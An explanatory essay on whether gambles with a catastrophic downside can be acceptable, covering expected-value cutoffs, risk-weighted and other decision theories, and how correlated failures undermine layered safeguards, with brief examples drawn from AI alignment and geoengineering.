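# Whether gambles with a catastrophic downside can be acceptable, and how layered safeguards fail

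## What a catastrophic gamble is and what safeguards are meant to do

A catastrophic gamble is an action whose likely results are worthwhile but whose worst possible outcome is mass death, extinction or a similar irreversible loss. The first atomic bomb test looked like one to physicists who saw a slight chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet may be another, and so may building an artificial intelligence that matches or outperforms people in every area. People who defend such an action usually say that the benefit is worth some danger and that safeguards keep the danger small. Judging whether the benefit is worth the danger is a matter for ethics and decision theory, but it requires an estimate of the danger. How much the safeguards reduce that danger is largely an engineering question.

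### The doubling gamble

Suppose humanity can either leave its future as it is, with value V, or take a gamble. The gamble has probability 1 − d of doubling the future's value and probability d of destroying the future, leaving nothing of value.

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and the expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Refusing has an expected value of V, since it has only one outcome. Accepting has an expected value of

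(1 − d) × 2V + d × 0 = 2(1 − d)V,

which is greater than V whenever d is below 50%. An expected-value maximiser, meaning someone who always takes the option with the highest expected value, would therefore accept a 49% chance of losing everything. Fifty per cent is this person's risk cutoff: the highest probability of catastrophe at which a given theory or model still recommends the action. A bigger prize raises the cutoff. If success multiplies the value of the future by k, the cutoff is 1 − 1/k, which comes to 90% for a tenfold gain and 99.9% for a thousandfold gain. For a project that would improve the future by only 0.1%, it is about one in 1,000.

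In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put a version of this gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Cowen offered a 51% chance of a second Earth against a 49% chance that "it all disappears", and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried, who had just said that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare, wondered how anyone could know the odds but did not turn the game down. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. The chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840, and all of the expected value comes from that one case, in which there are 1,024 Earths. Cowen suggested that the policy ends in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that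 it might end in "an enormously valuable existence".

Expected value, as used here, counts the second Earth as worth exactly as much as the first. Utility, a number for how good an outcome is, may rise more slowly than money, years of life or lives. If the destroyed future has a utility of 0, the present one 1 and the doubled one 1.5, the expected utility of accepting is 1.5(1 − d), and the cutoff falls from 50% to one third. If the doubled future has a utility of only 1.1, the cutoff is about 9%. Someone with a cutoff of one third will refuse the gamble at d = 40%, even though its expected value is 1.2V. This is an example of risk aversion, which means preferring a safer option to a gamble with an equal or higher expected amount of the good at stake.

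People can be risk-averse for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, while the other would enjoy a second as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Similarly, one person may refuse the doubling gamble because a second Earth seems to add little, while another values both Earths equally but still refuses to risk the one that exists. Standard expected utility theory has to represent both people as getting less utility from a second Earth than from the first, which is one reason some philosophers have proposed alternatives to it.

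### What sets a catastrophic loss apart

So far the calculation has counted the loss of the future as a zero, like any lost bet. Most people do not think of disasters that way, even much smaller ones. Austria observed two days of national mourning after the Kaprun train accident killed 155 people. Road accidents killed 552 people in the country in 2010, but Stefánsson remarks in *Catastrophic Risk* that few would call that a catastrophe.

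Definitions of catastrophe vary. Stefánsson reviews Martin Peterson's, which counts an outcome as catastrophic when its utility falls below some threshold, and Richard Posner's, which requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems to break with everything before it. Ralph Keeney compares risks with the same expected number of deaths and treats a smaller chance of more deaths as more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. An expected-utility calculation gives none of these features special weight, because a catastrophe affects the result only through its probability and utility.

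Extinction also differs from ordinary losses in practical ways, because nobody is left to correct the mistake, undo the damage or compensate the victims. Engineers normally improve their designs by learning from accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of air bags. Before air bags came into wide use around 1990, safety engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many body weights, but the bags still injured people on the road. Engineers then studied the real accidents and made the injuries rarer and milder. Insurance and disaster relief work because a loss strikes some people while others can still pay. The astronomer Martin Rees, in Project Syndicate's *Risking It All*, writes of scenarios so devastating that "even one occurrence would be too many".

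It also matters in itself that everyone suffers the loss together, which Stefánsson illustrates with an example. Ann and Bob are the only two doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. Under one policy, exactly one of them dies, chosen by chance. Under another, there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. The expected number of deaths is one under either policy, but only the second can leave the village without a doctor.

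In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) introduced the term "great downside dilemma" for any circumstance in which civilisation must decide whether to take a risk that will greatly improve the human condition if it works out, but may end civilisation if it does not. Baum starts with the example of playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most readers would not play, but someone penniless and sick, with few years left, might. Civilisation's willingness to gamble could likewise depend on how bad things would be otherwise. Baum asks whether humanity should launch an AI that has a 50% chance of killing everyone if, without it, humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else.

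On expected value alone, the answer is yes if a successful AI removes the other threats, because a 50% chance of survival is better than 40%. If success also doubled the value of the future, the risk cutoff would rise to 80%. Baum does not rely on this arithmetic alone. He considers a scheme to cool the planet with stratospheric particles, and suggests that if civilisation could endure ordinary global warming but not the scheme's failure, it may be best to abstain, however painful the warming and however unlikely the failure. This sets the risk cutoff at zero. That rule is clear when refusal is safe for civilisation, but much less clear in the AI example, where refusal carries a 60% risk.

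### Layers, margins and Swiss cheese

Few people would accept the full danger of an untested technology, but they accept the risk that remains after precautions. The usual precaution is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. An ancient fortress had inner walls behind its outer ones, and a nuclear plant has reliable normal operation, then surveillance, then emergency plans. The layers need not be physical. A strong early layer does not justify a weak later one, a lesson engineers drew from the *Titanic*, where the early barriers were improved while the lifeboats were neglected.

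Another precaution is to make a single component stronger than it should need to be. The safety margin is the gap between the load a system is expected to meet and the load it can bear, and the safety factor is the ratio of the second to the first. Builders commonly design bridges to withstand two or three times the predicted maximum load. Food regulators have traditionally set the highest permitted human dose of a substance at one hundredth of the highest dose, per kilogram of body weight, that had no observable ill effect on laboratory animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, margins and layers both protect against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability, as well as those to which somebody can, and this purpose is easy to overlook once people start calculating.

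The best-known picture of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each slice is a safeguard, and the holes are its weaknesses. A hazard that gets through one slice is normally stopped by the next, and harm follows only when holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance.

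The picture is popular but less well understood. Perneger surveyed 85 people, mostly in health-care policy and quality management, who said they knew it well. When asked how the picture would represent making a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although both are correct. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

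A larger difficulty is with the word "random", because one cause can open several holes. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of a hurried technologist who mislabels an x-ray and a surgeon, also hurried, who does not notice. AHRQ adds that such alignments are distressingly common in health care, and more frequent than they would be if the holes were independent.

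### What independence is worth

Take three safeguards, each of which fails once in every 100 demands. Failures are independent when one safeguard's failing does not change the probability that another fails. In that case the probabilities multiply, and all three fail together with probability

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose the failures are linked. The first safeguard still fails once in 100 demands, but when it fails, the second also fails half the time, and when both fail, the third fails half the time. The probability that all three fail is 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in 400. Each safeguard could still have the same record as before when tested alone. If the three always fail together, like the two doctors under the second policy, the joint probability is one in 100 and the extra safeguards add nothing.

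In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare independent and correlated failures. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, and once in ten when they are perfectly correlated. A single technique that fails once in 100 cases is safer than the ten perfectly correlated ones.

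The stacked safeguards of a real system usually lie somewhere between these extremes, and finding out where takes evidence. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. We can't conclude that the chance of all three failing is one in a billion, because one fire could destroy them all, or one mistaken maintenance procedure could damage them all. Engineers call it common-cause failure when two or more safeguards fail from a shared cause, and they have formulas for estimating it.

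Recent work on AI security also warns that layers of safeguards may not be independent. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling high-impact AI systems, treats independence as a design goal, since layers that share training data, underlying models or infrastructure fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone in this field recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". Working that out requires an estimate of how much the layers' failures depend on one another.

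### How an error about safeguards becomes an error about the gamble

The doubling gamble specified d, but for a real technology somebody has to estimate it. The estimate is commonly the probability that a dangerous situation arises multiplied by the probability that every safeguard then fails. Suppose that a project is certain to produce one dangerous situation, has the three safeguards just described, and would improve the future by 0.1%, so that an expected-value maximiser has a cutoff of about one in 1,000. If the safeguards are independent, d is one in a million and the project is easily acceptable. If they are linked as in the example, d is one in 400 and the project is unacceptable, even though the maximiser's values are the same. If the project would instead double the value of the future, the maximiser would accept it at either figure, so a mistake about independence matters most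 for people with low cutoffs and for projects with modest benefits.

An estimate of one in a million also depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report really gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

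P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is, should put the total chance of catastrophe at just over one in a million. The same calculation applies to the three safeguards. Someone who is 99% sure that they are independent, and thinks they would fail together once in 400 times if they are not, should put the chance of joint failure at about 26 in a million, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that they are not independent.

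Doubt could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is already tiny, almost any other figure is higher. They suggest reducing the doubt by finding a second argument independent of the first, so the problem of independence arises again, this time for arguments.

Dung and Mai conclude that if AI safety techniques fail in the same ways, the risk of catastrophe is much higher than it would otherwise be, and developers should proceed more cautiously. Baum describes a similar physical case, in which particles in the stratosphere are used to cool the planet. The particles fall out of the air within about five to ten years, and temperatures would rise rapidly if people stopped replacing them. Fear of that outcome is normally a good safeguard, because only incompetent or malicious people would stop. But a major war or a pandemic could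 force them to stop, just when the population was least able to cope with sudden heat. Baum cites an estimate of 0.1% to 1% a year for the probability of nuclear war. Over 500 years, that becomes a probability of about 39% to 99%, so a safeguard that looks dependable in any given year may well fail within the lifetime of the project.

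## What decision theory says about a small chance of catastrophe

Even someone who knew the exact probability of catastrophe would need a risk cutoff to compare it with. Decision theory, the study of how to choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain, offers several ways to set one. The standard method is to maximise expected utility. Most objections to it concern extreme cases, and a gamble with extinction is among the most extreme.

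### The case for expected utility

A common defence of maximising expected utility, that it gives the best results in the long run, does not apply to gambles that risk extinction. An insurer with a million policies can expect to end up close to the average result, so it makes sense for it to care about the average. After extinction, nobody is left to take the further gambles that would even out the loss.

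A better defence, which also covers single choices, comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s they proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, preferring one or counting them as equal.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
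- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is the same either way. The same goes for any other percentage.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B as long as the chance of C is small enough.

Continuity matters most for catastrophes. Let A be the future as it stands plus some trivial benefit, B the future as it stands, and C extinction. Continuity implies that some chance of extinction, perhaps one in a trillion trillion, is small enough to accept for the trivial benefit, so it rules out a risk cutoff of zero. People make a similar trade whenever they accept a slight extra chance of death by driving across town to save a few dollars.

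The theorem does not specify which utility function to use. If someone is indifferent about the doubling gamble when d is one third, the doubled future has a utility of 1.5 for them, and the theory only requires their other choices to be consistent with that number. For instance, if refusing carried a 10% chance of extinction, its expected utility would be 0.9, and they would have to accept the gamble at any d below 40%.

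Some moral views do determine the utilities. On the most natural form of utilitarianism, improving a million lives is a million times as good as improving one, so there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be. For someone who uses those values as utilities, the cutoff for an acceptable chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as the prize grows.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every alternative to the utilitarian's view also has an unpleasant feature. In the paper's example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, and each further swap again multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good trade. But after 50,000 of them, the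 ticket is worth a number of years written as 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, its chance of working is less than one in a billion trillion, and the person dies shortly afterwards.

A theory is reckless if, for any finite prize and any positive probability, however small, it ranks a gamble with that probability of winning some larger finite prize above getting the first prize for certain. A theory is timid if, for some prize and some chance of winning it, no larger prize could make up for a tiny percentage cut in that chance. Someone who is never timid will accept a long enough series of swaps like the devil's. If their preferences are transitive, they must then prefer the last ticket to the first, which makes them reckless. To avoid being either timid or reckless, they would have to give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before, although the last is no better than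 the first.

Beckstead and Thomas give matching definitions for bad outcomes. A negatively reckless person would rather suffer for 1,000 years for certain than face a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some much longer period. A negatively timid person would sometimes reject a far shorter period of suffering because it was very slightly more likely. In public policy, negative recklessness means accepting any finite loss to remove a tiny chance of a bad enough catastrophe, while negative timidity means that, past some point, a catastrophe a million times larger counts as hardly any worse.

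Timidity is hard to defend in detail, though it may look sensible. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A revised plan saves 10,000 people in 99% of the cases where the first would have worked, and 999 in the other 1%. That is surely an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one life off the smaller. After 1,000 changes in total, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, then a big enough prize can make up for the small cut in probability from 10% to 9.9%, which timidity denies.

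Recklessness also leads to a paradox. Given any prize, a reckless person can find a second so large that they prefer a 50% chance of it to the first, a third so large that they prefer a 25% chance of it to the second, and so on. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they win the second prize or toss again for the third, with the game continuing in this way through all the later prizes. They prefer this game to every prize in it, so whatever they win, they would rather give it back and play again. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) describes a choice in which such a player, foreseeing that they will trade away whatever they win, settles for a game that pays less on every possible run of tosses than another game whose winnings they could have kept.

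Philosophers usually call the reckless position fanaticism, and some defend it. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that those who reject it must accept worse conclusions, including that their practical judgements depend on distant events they cannot affect. Tarsney's middle view is that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and forbids only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. That seems about right for the doubling gamble. The paradoxes involve unlimited prizes, and they give no reason to think it irrational either to refuse or to accept a 40% chance of extinction in exchange for a doubled future.

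### Taking the gamble again and again

Ordinary risks add up, just as the devil's offers do. If an action carries a 1% chance of ruin and people take it 100 times, with independent results, the chance of surviving every round is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of ruin. Keeping the total below 1% would require a risk of about one in 10,000 per round. A risk cutoff that seems strict for a single project can therefore be very lax when applied to many.

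An expected-value maximiser may still approve of the whole series. Suppose each round survived makes the future 2% better. After 100 rounds, a surviving future is 7.2 times as good as the original, and multiplying by the 37% chance of survival gives an expected value of about 2.7 times the original. In Cowen's game, which has a 51% chance of doubling, expected value grows faster per round but survival is much less likely. Ten rounds raise the expected value by about 22% and leave a 0.12% chance of survival.

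With no limit on the number of rounds, a player who maximises expected value has no best plan, because stopping one round later always has a higher expected value. Yet a player who never stops is certain, or as good as certain, to lose everything.

Professional gamblers answer this with the Kelly criterion, which the Bell Labs physicist John Kelly published in 1956. A gambler who follows it bets the fraction of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For an even-money bet with probability p of winning, that fraction is 2p − 1. When p is 51%, the gambler bets 2% of their money each round, so they never go broke and their wealth typically grows by 0.02% a round. Over enough rounds, they almost certainly end up richer than someone who consistently bets a different fraction.

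The doubling gamble stakes the whole future, so a bettor cannot limit the stake to 2%. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a Kelly bettor refuses the gamble at any positive d, whatever the prize. The risk cutoff is therefore zero, which violates continuity. If refusing also carries some chance of extinction, both options have an expected logarithm of minus infinity, and the Kelly rule cannot rank them.

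Kelly's result does not prove that maximising expected value is a mistake, a point the economist Paul Samuelson argued for years. After ten rounds with a 51% chance of winning each, the Kelly bettor is ahead of the all-in bettor in 99.88% of cases, but has an expected gain of only 0.4%, compared with 22% for the all-in bettor. Which strategy is better depends on how much the player values the rare huge win. Someone for whom money has logarithmic utility should follow Kelly's rule, because it maximises their expected utility. Someone for whom every Earth counts equally will find the rule too cautious, even after taking into account that they will nearly always lose.

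### Giving more weight to the worst cases

Kelly's rule adjusts the utilities and leaves the probabilities alone. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead adjusts how much the probabilities count. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises her theory, called risk-weighted expected utility. List the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and write pᵢ for the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

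REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts with the lowest utility the person could get, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting it. The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%, so the person gives bad outcomes more weight than expected utility does.

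Buchak's example is a choice between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of ending at utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the dull job. With r(p) = p², it comes to

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10,

and the dull job wins easily.

The doubling gamble pays 2V with probability 1 − d and 0 otherwise. The same person accepts if (1 − d)² × 2V is greater than V, so d must be below 1 − 1/√2. The cutoff falls from 50% to about 29%, even though this person values the second Earth as much as the first.

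An old puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais gives one reason to add a third ingredient to the theory, even though a flatter utility curve could lower the cutoff just as well. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function over money can produce both preferences on its own, because the first pair of options is just the second pair with an 89% chance of $1 million added to each. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² produces both if getting nothing has zero utility and $5 million has between about 1.2 and 3 times the utility of $1 million.

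In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt cites another reason, a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 no matter how rich they were. If the shape of their utility curve alone explained this, they would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning any amount.

Buchak's theory gives up the independence condition, which the Allais preferences violate. Critics have argued that people who follow her formula can end up accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain, but Buchak disputes this. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2020), she also replies to the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who had argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational.

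The risk-weighted theory still permits gambles with a high chance of catastrophe. With r(p) = p², it accepts up to about a 97% chance of catastrophe for a thousandfold improvement. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if utility has no upper limit, the risk-weighted theory is just as reckless as the ordinary one, because any positive weight times a large enough prize exceeds the value of the safe option. Buchak has suggested that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Someone with that weighting (r(p) about p to the power 2.6) would still accept up to a 24% chance of losing the future in order to double its value.

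### When risk aversion favours extinction

Extinction has been the worst outcome in every example so far, but worse outcomes may be possible. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities concern the very long-run future. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a donor who can support either a Happy Future Fund, which reduces the risk of extinction and tries to improve future lives, or a Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew measures utility in years of extremely happy human life and assigns illustrative probabilities to four futures.

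| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: a billion years, 10 billion people | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: a billion years, 10 billion people | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A gift to the Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the other three probabilities in proportion. A gift to the Foundation does the reverse. Because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, a gift to the Fund raises the happy future's probability by 100 times as much. By ordinary expected utility, the gift to the Fund is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life.

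Now let r(p) be p to the power 1.5. This represents moderate risk aversion. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as much as seeing 35 for certain. The weight on the happy future drops from one in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from 10 in 100 million to about 15 in 100 million. Because the two futures are equally extreme, the miserable one now outweighs the happy one. Making both slightly more likely therefore does more harm than good, and the donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

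Pettigrew then extends the argument to donors who are not risk-averse. He imagines a climber leading a roped party towards a dangerous stretch. The leader cannot consult the others but knows that some of them would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should go down, and concludes that people who impose risks on others should give extra weight to the most cautious of them. Since most people are risk-averse, this could commit everyone to supporting the Foundation. Pettigrew does not urge anyone to donate. He expects many readers to reject the moral assumptions because they lead to this conclusion, and remains agnostic himself.

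The result depends heavily on the numbers. With the same weighting, the Fund is again the better choice if the miserable future is ten times less likely than Pettigrew supposes, or if the happy future is three times as good, perhaps because art and knowledge have a value beyond the pleasure they give. More risk aversion can reverse the result again. Buchak draws a different conclusion from her theory. An earlier draft by Pettigrew, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), reports that she used it to argue for spending a given sum on averting extinction rather than on the health of people alive now.

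Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that the donor has better options. A donor worried about a miserable future could work against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. It is better to shift a given amount of probability from misery to a happy or middling future than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that humanity is unlikely to end voluntarily, and that the violent ways of hastening its end could make a miserable future more likely. This seems to me the most damaging practical reply to Pettigrew, but it doesn't refute his theoretical point, because a donor who had only his options and accepted his numbers would still face his conclusion.

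The extension to donors who are not risk-averse is weaker. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent would explain more naturally why many people think the climber should turn back, although they do not claim that this duty exists. They also note that present choices affect which people will exist and how cautious they will be. For example, a child born earlier might grow up cautious and wish for the safer prospects of a child born later, while the later child would grow up bold and favour the earlier child's gamble. If the parent should defer to the child's attitude to risk, both choices are wrong.

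Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out how good the gamble is for each person and then combining the results. Pettigrew's calculation instead adds up everyone's welfare first and applies the risk weighting to the total. Mogensen's method has no clear meaning for people who would exist in only some outcomes, which includes nearly everyone in the long-run future.

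### Losses without limit

Pettigrew's worst future is terrible but finite. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* what can happen when losses have no limit. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, needs two assumptions.

The first is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Economists often use utility functions with this property. A simple one is −1 divided by consumption, where today's consumption is 1. Cutting consumption to a tenth lowers utility from −1 to −10, and cutting consumption to a hundredth lowers utility to −100.

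The second assumption is a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly as they become more extreme. Suppose each further tenfold drop in consumption is 100 times less likely than the last. Each drop is ten times worse but 100 times rarer, so the contributions to the expected loss shrink and their sum is finite. Suppose instead that the probability of n tenfold drops is proportional to 1/n³. Ten drops are 1,000 times less likely than one, but a billion times worse. The contributions grow without limit, so the expected loss is infinite.

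Weitzman derived the fat tail from a lack of data. Suppose that consumption growth follows a bell curve of unknown width. Anyone who estimates the width from limited observations has to allow for the possibility that it is much greater than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which has fat tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number makes them thin enough to avoid the conclusion that society should be willing to give up any share of what it has now for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

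Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He made the result finite by putting a floor under consumption, linked to the value that society places on its own survival. The result is still very sensitive to the floor. In the 1/n³ example, lowering it from a thousandth of today's consumption to a millionth makes the expected loss almost 100 times larger, and experience of mild climate change cannot show which floor is right.

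William Nordhaus, the economist who built one of the first models of climate economics, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. If the tail is thin enough, or if utility has a lower limit, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. The theorem's assumption about utility is also hard to believe, because it implies that people would give up nearly everything to remove even the smallest chance of consumption falling to zero. Here a standard economic formula leads to negative recklessness again. Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinite losses, but Weitzman's warning still applies, since a finite estimate can depend almost entirely on a guess about the worst cases.

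### An extra term for catastrophe

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky had the opposite complaint, that expected utility gives rare catastrophes too little weight. In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000), she proposed three axioms: a ranking of options must be continuous and linear in utilities, sensitive to rare events, and sensitive to frequent events. She calls a ranking insensitive to rare events if, whenever it places one option above another, changing the outcomes of sufficiently improbable events never reverses the order. Expected utility with bounded utilities is insensitive in this sense. Ranking options only by their worst case violates the third axiom.

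Chichilnisky proved that a ranking that satisfies all three is a weighted sum of an ordinary expected utility and a second part that responds only to events of vanishingly small probability. Nobody can write down an explicit formula for the second part, and the axioms do not determine how much weight it should get. It also has no separate role when there are only finitely many states of the world, each with a positive probability, as in the doubling gamble.

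A cruder rule, which values an option at 90% of its expected utility plus 10% of the utility of its worst outcome, gives some idea of how an extra term for catastrophe behaves. In the doubling gamble, the cutoff for acceptable risk becomes about 44%. For any project that improves the future by less than about 11%, the cutoff is zero. Under this rule, cutting the risk from one in a million to one in a trillion achieves almost nothing, while eliminating it produces a sudden gain. If refusing also carries some chance of extinction, both options have the same worst outcome, so the extra term cancels out and expected utility decides. Chichilnisky's own criterion is subtler, but any rule that gives extra weight to a catastrophe however improbable it becomes must violate the kind of continuity that makes a tiny risk of death acceptable for a small gain, as when people drive across town for a bargain.

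### Capping utility or ignoring tiny probabilities

The two most popular ways of avoiding recklessness are to put limits on utility and to ignore very small probabilities. Limits on utility leave the rest of the standard theory unchanged. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0 and a future k times as good as the present has a utility of 2k/(k + 1). The present then has a utility of 1, and no future can reach 2. The table compares the resulting cutoffs with those of the other rules.

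| Rule | Future 0.1% better | Twice as good | Ten times as good | 1,000 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.1% | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 0.05% | 29% | 68% | 97% |
| Utility capped at twice the present | 0.05% | 25% | 45% | just under 50% |
| Logarithmic utility (Kelly) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the cap both stops the cutoff from climbing towards 100% and avoids forcing it to zero. A lower limit on utility also removes the infinite loss in the dismal theorem. But the cutoff depends mostly on where the cap is set, and decision theory doesn't determine where that should be.

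Limits also make a theory timid. Beckstead and Thomas describe a theory with a lower limit that the suffering of ten billion people for a year would nearly reach. It has to rank two options that each depend on a coin toss. Under the first, ten billion people suffer for a year if the coin lands heads, and one person has an enjoyable day if it lands tails. Under the second, 10⁸⁰ people suffer on heads, and the one person has two enjoyable days on tails. The theory favours the second option, because the extra suffering hardly counts. Upper limits cause a related problem. If happiness in distant galaxies already brings the universe's total value close to the limit, lifting a billion people out of poverty would add almost no value.

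In the early eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring tiny probabilities. The simplest version of this idea treats any outcome less likely than some threshold as impossible. The answer then depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. With a threshold of one in a million, a 1% chance of extinction would count in full as a single outcome, but it would be ignored entirely if an analyst split it into 20,000 equally likely ways of going extinct.

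Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that sets aside the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, up to a fixed probability, and uses them only to break ties. Dividing an outcome into several less likely ones then makes no difference. But there is still an abrupt change at the threshold, where a slight increase in a catastrophe's probability takes it from mattering only in a tie to counting in full. The method also ignores risks that add up. If people took a million separate gambles, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, they could disregard every one of them and still face a 63% chance of ruin overall.

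Tarsney also points out that real decisions seldom involve a choice between no risk and a tiny one. They more often change a risk that is already substantial, say from 10% to 9.9999%. Both figures are far above any plausible threshold, so someone who ignores tiny probabilities would treat the change as an expected-value maximiser would. A rule that also ignored small differences in probability would lead to a cycle, in which a long series of apparent improvements ends where it began.

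A threshold also makes the decision depend heavily on the probability estimate. The three safeguards described earlier had a one in a million chance of failing together if their failures were independent, and a one in 400 chance if they were not. People who ignored any chance below one in 100,000 would therefore leave the catastrophe out of their calculation if they wrongly assumed independence.

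## Moral arguments about exposing other people to catastrophe

Decision theory is about how one person should weigh good results against bad ones, but in a catastrophic gamble nearly everyone who could die is someone other than the person choosing. A climber who accepts a 1% chance of death to reach a summit does nothing wrong. If the climb also sends rocks towards a village and gives every villager a 1% chance of death, the climber's enjoyment of the summit, however great, does not justify the climb.

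Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that probabilities and utilities leave out facts that matter morally, such as who creates a risk, who bears it and whether they agreed to it. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, with 0.9 compared with 10 for releasing the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him. Adding up gains and losses also hides how they are distributed. A polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear all the health risk and receive little of the money.

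A risk of extinction falls on everyone, so it does not single out one victim, as the repairman's case does. It can still resemble the case of the polluting factory if a few people choose the gamble and take most of the benefit.

### Consent and the right not to be put at risk

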